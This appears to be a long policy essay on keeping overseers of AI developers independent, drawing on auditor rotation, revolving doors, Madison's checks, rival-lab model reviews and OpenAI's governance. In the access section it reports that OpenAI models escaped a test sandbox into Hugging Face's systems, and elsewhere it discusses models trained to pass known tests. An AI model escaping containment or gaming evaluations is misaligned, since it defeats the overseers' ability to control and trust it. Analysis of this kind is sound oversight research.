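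Rotation can also lead to corruption if the officials who assign posts sell them. The political scientist Robert Wade described in 1982 how irrigation engineers in southern India paid for transfers to posts where they could collect more bribes. Frequent moves gave their superiors more posts to sell, much as the demes had sold posts in Athens.

### Changing the partner or changing the firm

Company auditing offers a more realistic test. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a public company must hand over to a colleague after five years, but the audit firm may stay indefinitely. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow extensions.

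Changing the audit partner seems to help in some settings. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang reported in 2014 that auditors in China made companies correct their draft accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase in the new partner's first year suggests that a newcomer catches errors her predecessor would have missed. The increase in the departing partner's last year suggests that a partner is more careful when she knows a colleague will soon take over and go through her work.

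American evidence is less encouraging. In 2021, Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz reported little sign in the US audit regulator's confidential inspection data that audit quality declined during a partner's five years. They also found little sign that it improved after a new partner took over, which may be because there was little decline to reverse.

It may not matter much whether the new audit partner knows the outgoing one. CUHK Business School describes research by Donghui Wu on Chinese audit firms, which found no evidence of worse audits when the two had close connections. That is reassuring for a profession with few specialists, although the new partner could be reluctant to expose a friend's mistakes.

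Changing the whole audit firm removes more ties to the company but loses more knowledge of it. Italy has required such changes since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues reported in 2015 that the quality of Italian companies' audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's term. Incoming firms also charged less at first and made up for the discount later. On this evidence, rotating partners has modest benefits and drawbacks, while the case for rotating firms is weaker. Under either kind of rotation, the company still pays its auditor.

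### Banks examined in turn

US law created a natural experiment by making state and federal regulators take turns examining the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied banks with state charters from 1996 to 2010. The examiners alternated every 12 or 18 months and graded each bank's soundness from 1 (best) to 5. The schedule was fixed in advance, so a bank in trouble could not choose the more lenient examiner.

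Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades, reversing some of the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the grades for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital after a federal examination. More banks failed in states where the gap between the two regulators was larger, so the state examiners' leniency seems to have been harmful.

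The researchers looked for corruption, including the hope of jobs at banks, and found no support for it. State regulators were more lenient where they lacked money and skilled staff, and where local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about the local economy. Replacing one state examiner with another from the same office would not have fixed these failures of competence and shared outlook.

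Researchers could measure the leniency only because banks alternated between regulators. But Agarwal and colleagues found that alternating was more lenient overall than having the tougher regulator examine a bank every time. Some banks also appear to have tidied up their accounts as a federal examination approached, which suggests that rotation works better when those being overseen can't predict who will examine them next.

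### Inspectors who work on site

Some overseers work every day inside the organisation they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors, usually at least two, at each nuclear power plant site. They can walk through the plant, attend meetings and notice small changes that a visitor would miss. To keep them objective, the commission has generally limited each posting to seven years. US bank regulators also keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, and usually move the head of each team after about five years.

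Limits of five or seven years are based on the assumption that closeness develops slowly. Evidence from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, suggests that it can develop faster. After the 2008 financial crisis, the bank's president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which staff avoided disagreement and deferred to the banks they supervised. One employee told Beim about seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

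A newcomer may not be able to make her colleagues less cautious about confronting a bank. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and lost her job after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In the recordings, colleagues are cautious about confronting Goldman, even over a deal that her boss thought was "legal but shady". Segarra said that the Fed dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed denied this, and the courts threw out her lawsuit without deciding why she lost her job. Whichever account is right, the recordings suggest that the pressure on an examiner can come from her own colleagues, who would still be there after she rotated to examining another bank.

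On-site work also lets organizations assess their overseers as potential recruits. A US Senate inquiry reported in 2004 that the government's chief examiner at Riggs Bank had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering, and had later taken a senior job there. Congress responded by barring senior examiners from working for a bank they had examined until a year after leaving the government.

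### Does the hope of a later job make overseers lenient?

Moves like this are common. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* cites a finding by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that former staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed 789 notices over five years that they intended to represent companies before the agency. This is evidence of many possible conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show that any of these staff went easy on a future employer.

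The best evidence that some overseers favour future employers comes from the US patent office. Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million decisions to examiners' later careers. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical group, so examiners could not simply pick good applications from firms they liked.

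Examiners who later left for a law firm granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to that firm than to others. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area as their eventual employer, perhaps because they hoped one of those firms would hire them. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to favoured firms were of lower quality, with 21–27% fewer later patents citing them.

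A patent examiner might approve a firm's applications and also apply for a job there simply because the applications were good and the examiner came to admire the firm. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where examiners had gone to university, which was settled before they made any decisions. Examiners who later left tended to find jobs near their old university, and they had granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. This difference is hard to explain unless some hope of future employment influenced the decisions of those who left.

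SEC lawyers seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. If they had been trying to please future employers, their cases should have had more lenient outcomes.

SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been tougher while at the agency. Moving from the middle of the specialisation scale to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages and with increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. These firms want lawyers who understand how to win SEC cases, and a young prosecutor can show that she does by winning them.

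The SEC study by deHaan and colleagues covers only cases that the SEC filed, so it would miss a lawyer who helped a company earlier by recommending no charges. They also found some weaker outcomes among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The patent study compares how one examiner treated different firms, but the SEC study mostly compares lawyers with each other, so it could miss a lawyer who was tough in general but made an exception for one prospective employer.

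Even so, the two results are compatible, because the jobs reward different things. A patent examiner makes many small decisions, with her name and the law firm's on the paperwork, and the firm benefits from each patent she grants. A prosecutor's results are public and display her skill. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly concludes that such moves are more desirable at some agencies than at others. Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*.

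Staff already move between AI evaluators and developers. The prospect of such a move could make evaluators tougher or more lenient, depending largely on whether developers hire them for their skill at finding flaws or for their friendly contacts. An evaluator whose reports are confidential can't easily show outsiders her skill, so she has less to gain from being tough.

### What a cooling-off period can do

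De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that the hope of a later job can sway overseers without any agreement for a whistleblower to expose, because overseers only have to notice that lenient colleagues were hired. One remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former overseers may not work for the companies they oversaw.

Many limits on later jobs are narrow. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not represent clients before the SEC for a year. But he could still advise colleagues and clients behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. A rule like this stops former officials from using their contacts openly, but it does little to remove the reward for leniency, because they can start drawing their new salaries at once.

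A full ban on employment is stronger, but a short one may only delay the reward. The overseer in the earlier example earns $300,000 a year, could earn $200,000 in an ordinary job, and hopes for $1 million from the company she oversees. Over five years, she would earn $1.5 million if she stayed in her post, and $4.2 million if she left and had to wait out a one-year ban in an ordinary job. Even with a four-year ban she would earn $1.8 million, and she would continue to earn the higher salary afterwards.

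This calculation overstates the temptation because it treats the job as certain. No contract binds the company to hire her years later, when its managers may have changed and her knowledge may be out of date. A ban of two or three years could therefore weaken the temptation considerably in a field that moves as fast as AI. The ban would need to cover everyone with power over a developer, because a rule that applied only to evaluators would not have covered the trustee who joined Anthropic.

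Longer bans also make it harder to recruit good people. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their results as a case for cooling-off periods, since the prospect of a private job may attract talented examiners and make them work harder. deHaan and colleagues add that the SEC would probably have to pay more if it barred staff from taking private jobs later. One answer is to pay former overseers during the ban. At $300,000 a year, a two-year ban would cost $600,000 a person, which is a lot for a charity that tests AI models but very little compared with the stakes of a major release.

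### Lost knowledge and short horizons

An overseer who will leave in a year has little reason to start an investigation that takes three, or to build tests that only her successor will use. She may also prefer to leave an awkward problem for the next person. A long single term avoids much of this. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a single 15-year term, so he has time to learn the job and no reappointment to worry about. But a long term makes a bad appointment more harmful, and somebody must still be able to dismiss an overseer for misconduct.

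Staggered terms are another way to keep knowledge. Plato's examiners joined three at a time, so most of the board always had experience. For AI evaluations, an organisation could keep its technical staff and, every few years, change who signs the report, provided that it also watched the staff. Otherwise, the person who signs could come to depend on the staff, as Qing magistrates depended on their local functionaries.

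Overseers can sometimes become more independent while staying in the same job. Chu, Fisman and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Centralization and Audit Quality*, studied a 2016 reform in six Chinese provinces that moved control of city auditors' budgets and appointments from the cities to the provinces. Detection of suspicious spending rose by more than 50% compared with other provinces. It rose even where the auditors had been in their posts before the reform, so new people can't explain the improvement. The researchers credit better incentives and more money. Where knowledge is scarce, it may therefore be better to change who controls an experienced overseer's budget and career than to replace her.

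### Choosing AI overseers by lot

Most proposals to use sortition for AI would have ordinary people decide policy but not inspect anything. Aviv Ovadya, who works on technology and democracy, argued in 2023 that AI companies and governments should put contested decisions to assemblies of people chosen by lot. In 2024 Belgium gathered 60 randomly selected residents to advise on AI policy in the European Union. Such an assembly would be hard to bribe in advance, and few of its members would have careers in AI to protect. But they would need experts to explain the evidence, and whoever chose the experts could influence the result.

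A lottery among qualified people, like the one that assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat, would suit inspection better. But if only three or four organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model, a developer could stay on good terms with all of them, and choosing one at random would give the public little protection.

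## When do several overseers check one another?

Several overseers check one another when each has the power and a reason to stop the others, and when no single influence can corrupt them all. Where only a few organisations can inspect a frontier AI model, using all of them and giving each a reason to expose the others' mistakes might protect the public better than choosing one by lot. Writers on constitutions worked out the idea of mutual checks in the eighteenth century.

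### Montesquieu's three powers

Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that anyone with power tends to abuse it until something stops them. He therefore wanted governments arranged so that "power should be a check to power".

Montesquieu distinguished the powers to make laws, to carry them out, and to judge disputes and crimes. A ruler who both makes and enforces the laws can write tyrannical ones to enforce tyrannically. A judge who also makes the laws has arbitrary control over people's lives, and a judge who commands the police can become an oppressor.

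Montesquieu wanted the three powers to check one another. In his idealised account of England, the king could veto laws but not write them. The legislature could examine how ministers carried out its laws. It also granted taxes one year at a time, because a king with a permanent income would no longer depend on the legislature.

He also saw that dividing an organisation on paper may achieve nothing. Venice had separate bodies for legislating, governing and judging, but nobles filled all of them, so he thought they were almost a single power. He was less alert to the same problem in England, where the king's ministers sat in Parliament and used jobs and pensions to win votes there.

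### Madison's means and motives

James Madison took up the argument in 1788 in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed US Constitution. Critics complained that the Constitution mixed the three powers, for example by letting the president veto laws. Madison agreed in *Federalist* 47 that putting all three in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny". But he read Montesquieu as objecting only when whoever holds the whole of one power also holds the whole of another. On that reading, a branch could have a share in another's work. Madison thought this was necessary, because a branch with no say over the others couldn't resist them.

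In *Federalist* 48, Madison used the experience of Virginia and Pennsylvania to argue that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", were not enough. Virginia's constitution declared that the branches must be separate, but the governor and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and it came to dominate them. Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson on that legislature: "One hundred and seventy-three despots would surely be as oppressive as one." In Pennsylvania, a Council of Censors set up to report on whether officials were obeying the state constitution found that the legislature had repeatedly broken it and had changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed.

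Madison's remedy in *Federalist* 51 is to give the people who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. The means include the president's veto and the Senate's power to reject appointments. The motive is ambition. A senator who enjoys power will defend the Senate's powers because they are also his own. Plato tried to protect the city by removing the guardians' private interests, whereas Madison wanted to use officials' private interests to make them watch each other.

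An overseer can lose both the means and the motive to check another that controls its pay. Madison wrote that if judges or the president depended on the legislature for their salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". The Constitution therefore forbids Congress to cut a judge's salary, or to raise or cut a president's during his term. Congress still controls the budgets of the departments the president runs, as Montesquieu would have wanted. So it can make sense to protect an overseer's personal income while leaving the overseer's budget open to challenge.

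The argument has a gap even if everyone behaves as Madison expected. Ambition gives officials a reason to defend their own powers, but much misconduct by others doesn't threaten those powers. An agency that quietly stops inspecting factories takes no power from Congress or the courts, so neither has much motive to notice.

### When a party joins what the constitution divides

The main objection to Madison is that officials may care more about their party than about their branch. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes make this case in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). A senator from the president's party usually gains when the president succeeds, and he may lose his seat if he attacks a president his voters like. They argue that the branches compete when different parties control them and mostly cooperate when one party controls both.

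Madison described a similar case in *Federalist* 50. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors had split into two hostile parties, with the same members on opposite sides of every question, however unrelated. Several censors had also held office during the period they were reviewing. Madison's partial answer was to make it hard for any one group to control the whole government. Voters would choose the House, state legislatures the Senate, and electors the president, all for terms of different lengths. A large country would also contain too many interests for a single majority to hold together for long.

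National parties formed within a few years anyway, and Madison helped found one of them. But separate elections still provide some of the check he hoped for, because American voters have split control of the presidency and Congress between the parties most of the time since 1969.

Evidence on how much party matters is mixed. David Mayhew reported in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that Congress held major, well-publicised investigations of the executive about as often under one-party control as under divided control. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz, in *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008), counted a broader range of hearings over a longer period and found more of them when control was divided. Party loyalty doesn't always prevent scrutiny. In 1941 a Democratic Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman, also a Democrat, which exposed waste in a Democratic president's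 military programme.

Levinson and Pildes suggest giving powers directly to the opposition party. Germany does this to some extent by letting a quarter of the members of its parliament force an inquiry that the majority doesn't want. Whether overseers of any kind check one another depends on who can promote or replace them and whose approval they want. For instance, Anthropic's founders and trustees both have votes over the company, but they are two separate checks only if the two groups are able to disagree.

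### Three overseers in numbers

Suppose three overseers review the same decision, and each fails to notice or report a serious danger 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that something they share, such as a funder or a circle of friends, corrupts all three at once 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time they fail independently, as before. The chance that all three fail is then:

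0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008) = 0.1072, or about 10.7%

This is more than thirteen times as high. Each overseer has also become less reliable individually and now fails 28% of the time, but that explains little of the increase. Three independent overseers with that failure rate would all fail together only 2.2% of the time.

Adding a fourth overseer would reduce the chance of joint failure from 10.7% to 10.1%, and even a hundred overseers could not bring it below 10%. Keeping the original three but halving the chance of the shared corruption would reduce it to about 5.8%. It is therefore worth finding out what the existing overseers have in common before adding another.

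Strict checking also has a cost. Suppose each overseer wrongly objects to 10% of good decisions, and any one of them can veto. A good decision survives only if all three approve it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. The overseers therefore block about 27% of good decisions. Requiring two objections reduces this sharply but lets more dangerous decisions through:

| Objections needed to block | Dangerous decisions allowed, independent overseers | Dangerous decisions allowed, with the shared cause | Good decisions blocked |
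|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8% | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 19.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 53.9% | 0.1% |

The best rule depends on how common dangers are and how bad it is to miss one. Imagine 100 proposed releases of AI models, five of them dangerous, and three independent overseers. Compared with requiring two objections, letting any one overseer veto a release would stop about 0.5 more dangerous releases on average, but would wrongly block 23 more safe ones. The single veto is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 48 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. It could easily be worthwhile if a veto only delays a release for two weeks while somebody investigates, but it is harder to justify if a veto ends the product.

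### How extra overseers can make oversight worse

These calculations assume that overseers work just as hard when others are watching too, but people often don't. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students talking over an intercom heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The other listeners were recordings, but if five real people each had an independent 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be about 84%, almost the same as for one person who thought they were alone.

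This diffusion of responsibility can cancel out the benefit of having several overseers. If three overseers each fail 60% of the time because each expects the others to catch any problem, all three will fail 21.6% of the time. One careful overseer who fails 20% of the time would be slightly better. The effect may be weaker in real emergencies than in the laboratory. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security footage of street conflicts in three countries and found that somebody intervened in about nine cases out of ten, and more often when more people were present. But everyone present can see a street fight, whereas an evaluator who skips a tedious test can assume that somebody else ran it. Giving each overseer a named task and publishing the assignments makes that assumption harder.

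The political scientist Scott Sagan raises two further problems in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), about guards at nuclear sites. First, people may take more risks because they believe the extra protection has made them safer. A developer might release a more dangerous model because three evaluators had looked at it. Second, extra guards are also extra people with access who might betray the site. In 1984, two of the many guards of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, shot her. Every outside evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another person who could leak it.

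Forum shopping means choosing whichever overseer is likely to be most lenient. If a developer needs approval from only one of three overseers and can try each in turn, all three must object to block a decision. In the example above, nearly half of dangerous decisions would get through, compared with 20% if one overseer had sole responsibility.

In 2007 Countrywide, then one of the largest mortgage lenders in the US, switched its bank's federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Both regulators were funded by fees from the banks they supervised, so each would lose income when a bank left. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the new regulator. A bank has less room to choose its regulator when examiners alternate on a fixed schedule, as state and federal examiners did.

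Overseers may also collude with one another. Two agencies that could embarrass each other may both find it easier to keep quiet, even without discussing it. Strulovici objected that each guard in Hurwicz's circle could trade silence with the next. Rival interests make such a bargain less attractive but don't rule it out, because rivals who meet repeatedly can also do each other favours.

### Should rival AI developers review each other's models?

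Competitors have the skills to judge a frontier model and a strong reason to find fault with it. In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, suggested that leading developers review one another's new models, with a week or two of early access. He said that "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Under his proposal, the government would step in only if a company raised a security problem that another was failing to address.

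In September Musk extended the idea to China. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports his proposal that the two countries' top firms evaluate each other's models before release. In a talk that month, published in abridged form in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* (李), he said a developer could let competitors run their own safety tests on a new model through an API, a connection that lets outside software send it requests. His main argument was that developers can't be relied on to assess their own models, because they stop noticing their own mistakes, much as writers do, and may train a model to do well on familiar tests without making it safer.

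Rival AI companies have already tried checking each other in a limited way. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for joint safety tests meant to find blind spots in each company's own checks, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. In the results, published in August 2025, Anthropic criticized two of OpenAI's models as too willing to help with simulated misuse. But the companies tested models that were already on sale, which is much less sensitive than testing unreleased ones. They later came close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

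Software companies have a longer record of checking one another's security. Since 2014, a Google team called Project Zero has looked for security flaws in Google's and other companies' products, and has normally published them after 90 days whether or not the company has fixed them. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release a repair, and Microsoft complained publicly. The arrangement works fairly well because Google can study products anyone can buy and other engineers can reproduce the flaws. Engineers could also reproduce flaws found in an unreleased AI model, but reviewers couldn't buy the model to study it.

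A developer reviewing a rival's model has a reason to find real dangers and also to exaggerate small ones, since a delay could win it customers. Requiring reviewers to submit the exact requests that made a model misbehave would limit false alarms, because a third party could repeat them and judge how serious the problem is. This would do less about dangers that every developer's models share, because a company gains little by exposing a fault that its own product also has.

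#### Access and secrecy

Curi (2026) points out in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that developers would take part in Musk's plan voluntarily. A company that disliked its first review could refuse the next one. Madison's argument about salaries applies here, since a reviewer whose access depends on the developer's goodwill is independent in name only.

A review through an API also covers only part of the danger, because it shows how a model responds to requests but not how the company trained it or how staff use it internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation, its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rival's review shortly before release could have come too late to prevent such an incident.

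Developers also have reason to fear that a reviewer will copy their work. One method is distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Musk replies that records of the reviewer's requests would reveal any attempt. The records probably would reveal an attempt that involved huge numbers of unusual requests, but they would not stop a competitor from learning what a new product can do and adjusting its own plans. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats but not unreleased models.

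The records create a problem for the reviewer too, because the developer can see the tests and train its next model to pass them. Musk has also suggested making the testing tools public, which would let more people improve them but would make it easier to train a model to pass the tests. A reviewer would need to keep some tests secret and change them often.

Musk compares his plan to the American film industry's rating system, which studios set up under the threat of government censorship. But the studios' trade association employs parents to rate the films, and studios pay a fee for each rating, so the system is closer to an industry-funded inspector than to review by competitors. Audiences can also watch a film afterwards and decide whether its rating was fair.

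#### Collusion between reviewers

Two developers that regularly review each other's models could both profit from being lenient. Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting a flaw in a rival's model delays its release and brings the reviewer $200 million in extra sales. The delay costs the rival $300 million, because some of its customers go to a third company. If both models have flaws and both reviewers report them, each company ends up $100 million worse off than if neither had. A company that reports while the other stays silent gains $200 million once, but then loses $100 million in each later round because the other retaliates by reporting too. Staying silent is more profitable if they expect more than two further rounds.

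A third reviewer that gains from both delays could disrupt this arrangement. Personal hostility might also help. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, describes Musk as a bitter critic of OpenAI, which he co-founded, and recalls that former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic after disagreeing with OpenAI's chief executive. But these people once worked together and may still share many assumptions about AI, so they could miss the same danger despite their hostility.

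Regular meetings also give competitors a chance to make deals at their customers' expense. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, while OpenAI's Altman said his company would not wait for a waiver.

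AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

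Reviewing a rival's model is very different from agreeing to slow down, and it may not need an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work in general than the debate suggests. A broad exemption could make reviews worse, because rivals are useful reviewers only while they compete. Guidance that allowed companies to exchange test results, but not release dates or prices, would protect more of their competitive motive.

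#### Reviews between the US and China

Chinese reviewers would be less likely than American ones to share funders or friends with an American developer, or to hope for a job there. Such ties are the kind of shared influence that raised joint failure to 10.7% in the example, and Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials describe the AI research community as small and close-knit. Companies in rival countries would also find it harder to trade favours without their governments objecting.

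The same distance makes access much harder to arrange. An unreleased model that is good at finding software flaws could be a weapon for whoever gets it first, and a week or two of early access might be enough to use it. Neither government is likely to permit such access readily. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments did discuss AI in September, but talks between officials are a much smaller step than letting a foreign competitor test a secret product.

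Companies could begin with models whose developers have already published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and test these models without permission, and many of the best are Chinese. Reviewers would be too late to stop the release, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, but they could still warn users and influence the next version. For unreleased models, each side could send its tests instead of asking for access, and the developer could run them on its own computers. The reviewer would then need a way to confirm that the developer had tested the model it was about to release and not a safer one.

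## Can a company's own board or trust hold it to account?

A board or trust can hold its company to account if it has the legal power to stop the company and if the people the company depends on will accept its decision. Directors have a large advantage over rival developers and foreign reviewers because they can demand internal documents and dismiss the chief executive, while outsiders would see only what the company agreed to show them. But a board can't train a model or supply the computers, so it needs the cooperation of those who can. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was reinstated within days after most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power.

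### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. The three independent directors met Plato's condition fairly well, because they held no shares in the business and so could not get richer by keeping quiet.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave the public almost no further explanation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, had no seat on the board and got only a few minutes' warning. Three days later it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless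 the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Investors also pressed the board hard, as Stokel-Walker recalls. By the night of 21 November the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had removed him gave up their seats.

The directors still had the legal authority to keep their new chief executive and let the staff leave. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission. But the same engineers would then have built the same kind of AI at Microsoft, whose board had no such mission. The staff's threat to leave therefore worked even on directors who didn't care about money, because holding to their decision might have defeated its purpose.

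Employees had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them in a sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Many employees may also have trusted Altman more than directors they hardly knew, who had not explained themselves. It is hard to tell how much each motive contributed. Hurwicz pointed out that an honest overseer also needs standing. Altman had far more of it with the staff than the directors did.

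The new directors commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which found in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. The case is therefore little evidence of how a board would handle a dangerous model. It is better evidence of what can happen when a board uses its strongest power without first securing the support of staff and investors.

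### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after two leaders of its safety research, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Altman sat on the committee (Fortune, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left it that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

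OpenAI's current structure dates from October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. OpenAI had planned to end that control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf because a charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors.

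Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the terms on which she would not object to the new structure, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed similar ones:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand safeguards and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
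- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The power to halt a release may be more useful than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Few engineers would resign over a three-week delay, so the committee could use this power without risking another revolt. But the committee would still need to know when to halt a release, and its part-time members depend on the company's staff for most of their evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the committee has used this power. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, he declined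 to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

The rule about ignoring shareholders is unusually strong, but it applies only to questions of safety and security. If the company wants to release a model in March and its safety researchers want until June, the directors could treat this as a safety question or as an ordinary scheduling question. If they treat it as scheduling, they may consider the lost revenue.

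A more basic weakness is that the Foundation and the company have mostly the same directors. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* records that every Foundation director except Kolter served on both boards in October 2025. Altman had a seat on each, and Bret Taylor chairs both. When the Foundation's board considers removing the company's directors, most of its members are therefore considering whether to remove themselves. Montesquieu made a similar complaint about Venice, where nobles filled all the supposedly separate bodies.

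One argument for some overlap between the boards is that a separate board might learn of a problem only after the company had decided what to do about it, just as Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only after it had been decided. But an observer can attend the same meetings and read the same papers without sharing responsibility for the decisions. The attorneys general seem to have accepted this reasoning for two directors, and the case for applying it to a majority looks just as good.

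### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a director of the Foundation, a member of its safety committee and only a non-voting observer at the company, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. His appointment seems to have given the Foundation its second director without a seat on the company's board, about seven weeks before the attorneys general's deadline.

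Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2023 he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Axios wrote about his government work in the past tense, but the Foundation described him as a current senior adviser at the center. He has promised to recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law for US officials, also covers the interests of organisations they serve, so some recusal was unavoidable. Excluding him from every evaluation makes sense because a harsh report on a competitor's model could benefit OpenAI, but the government loses the help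 of one of the few people who know how to do this work.

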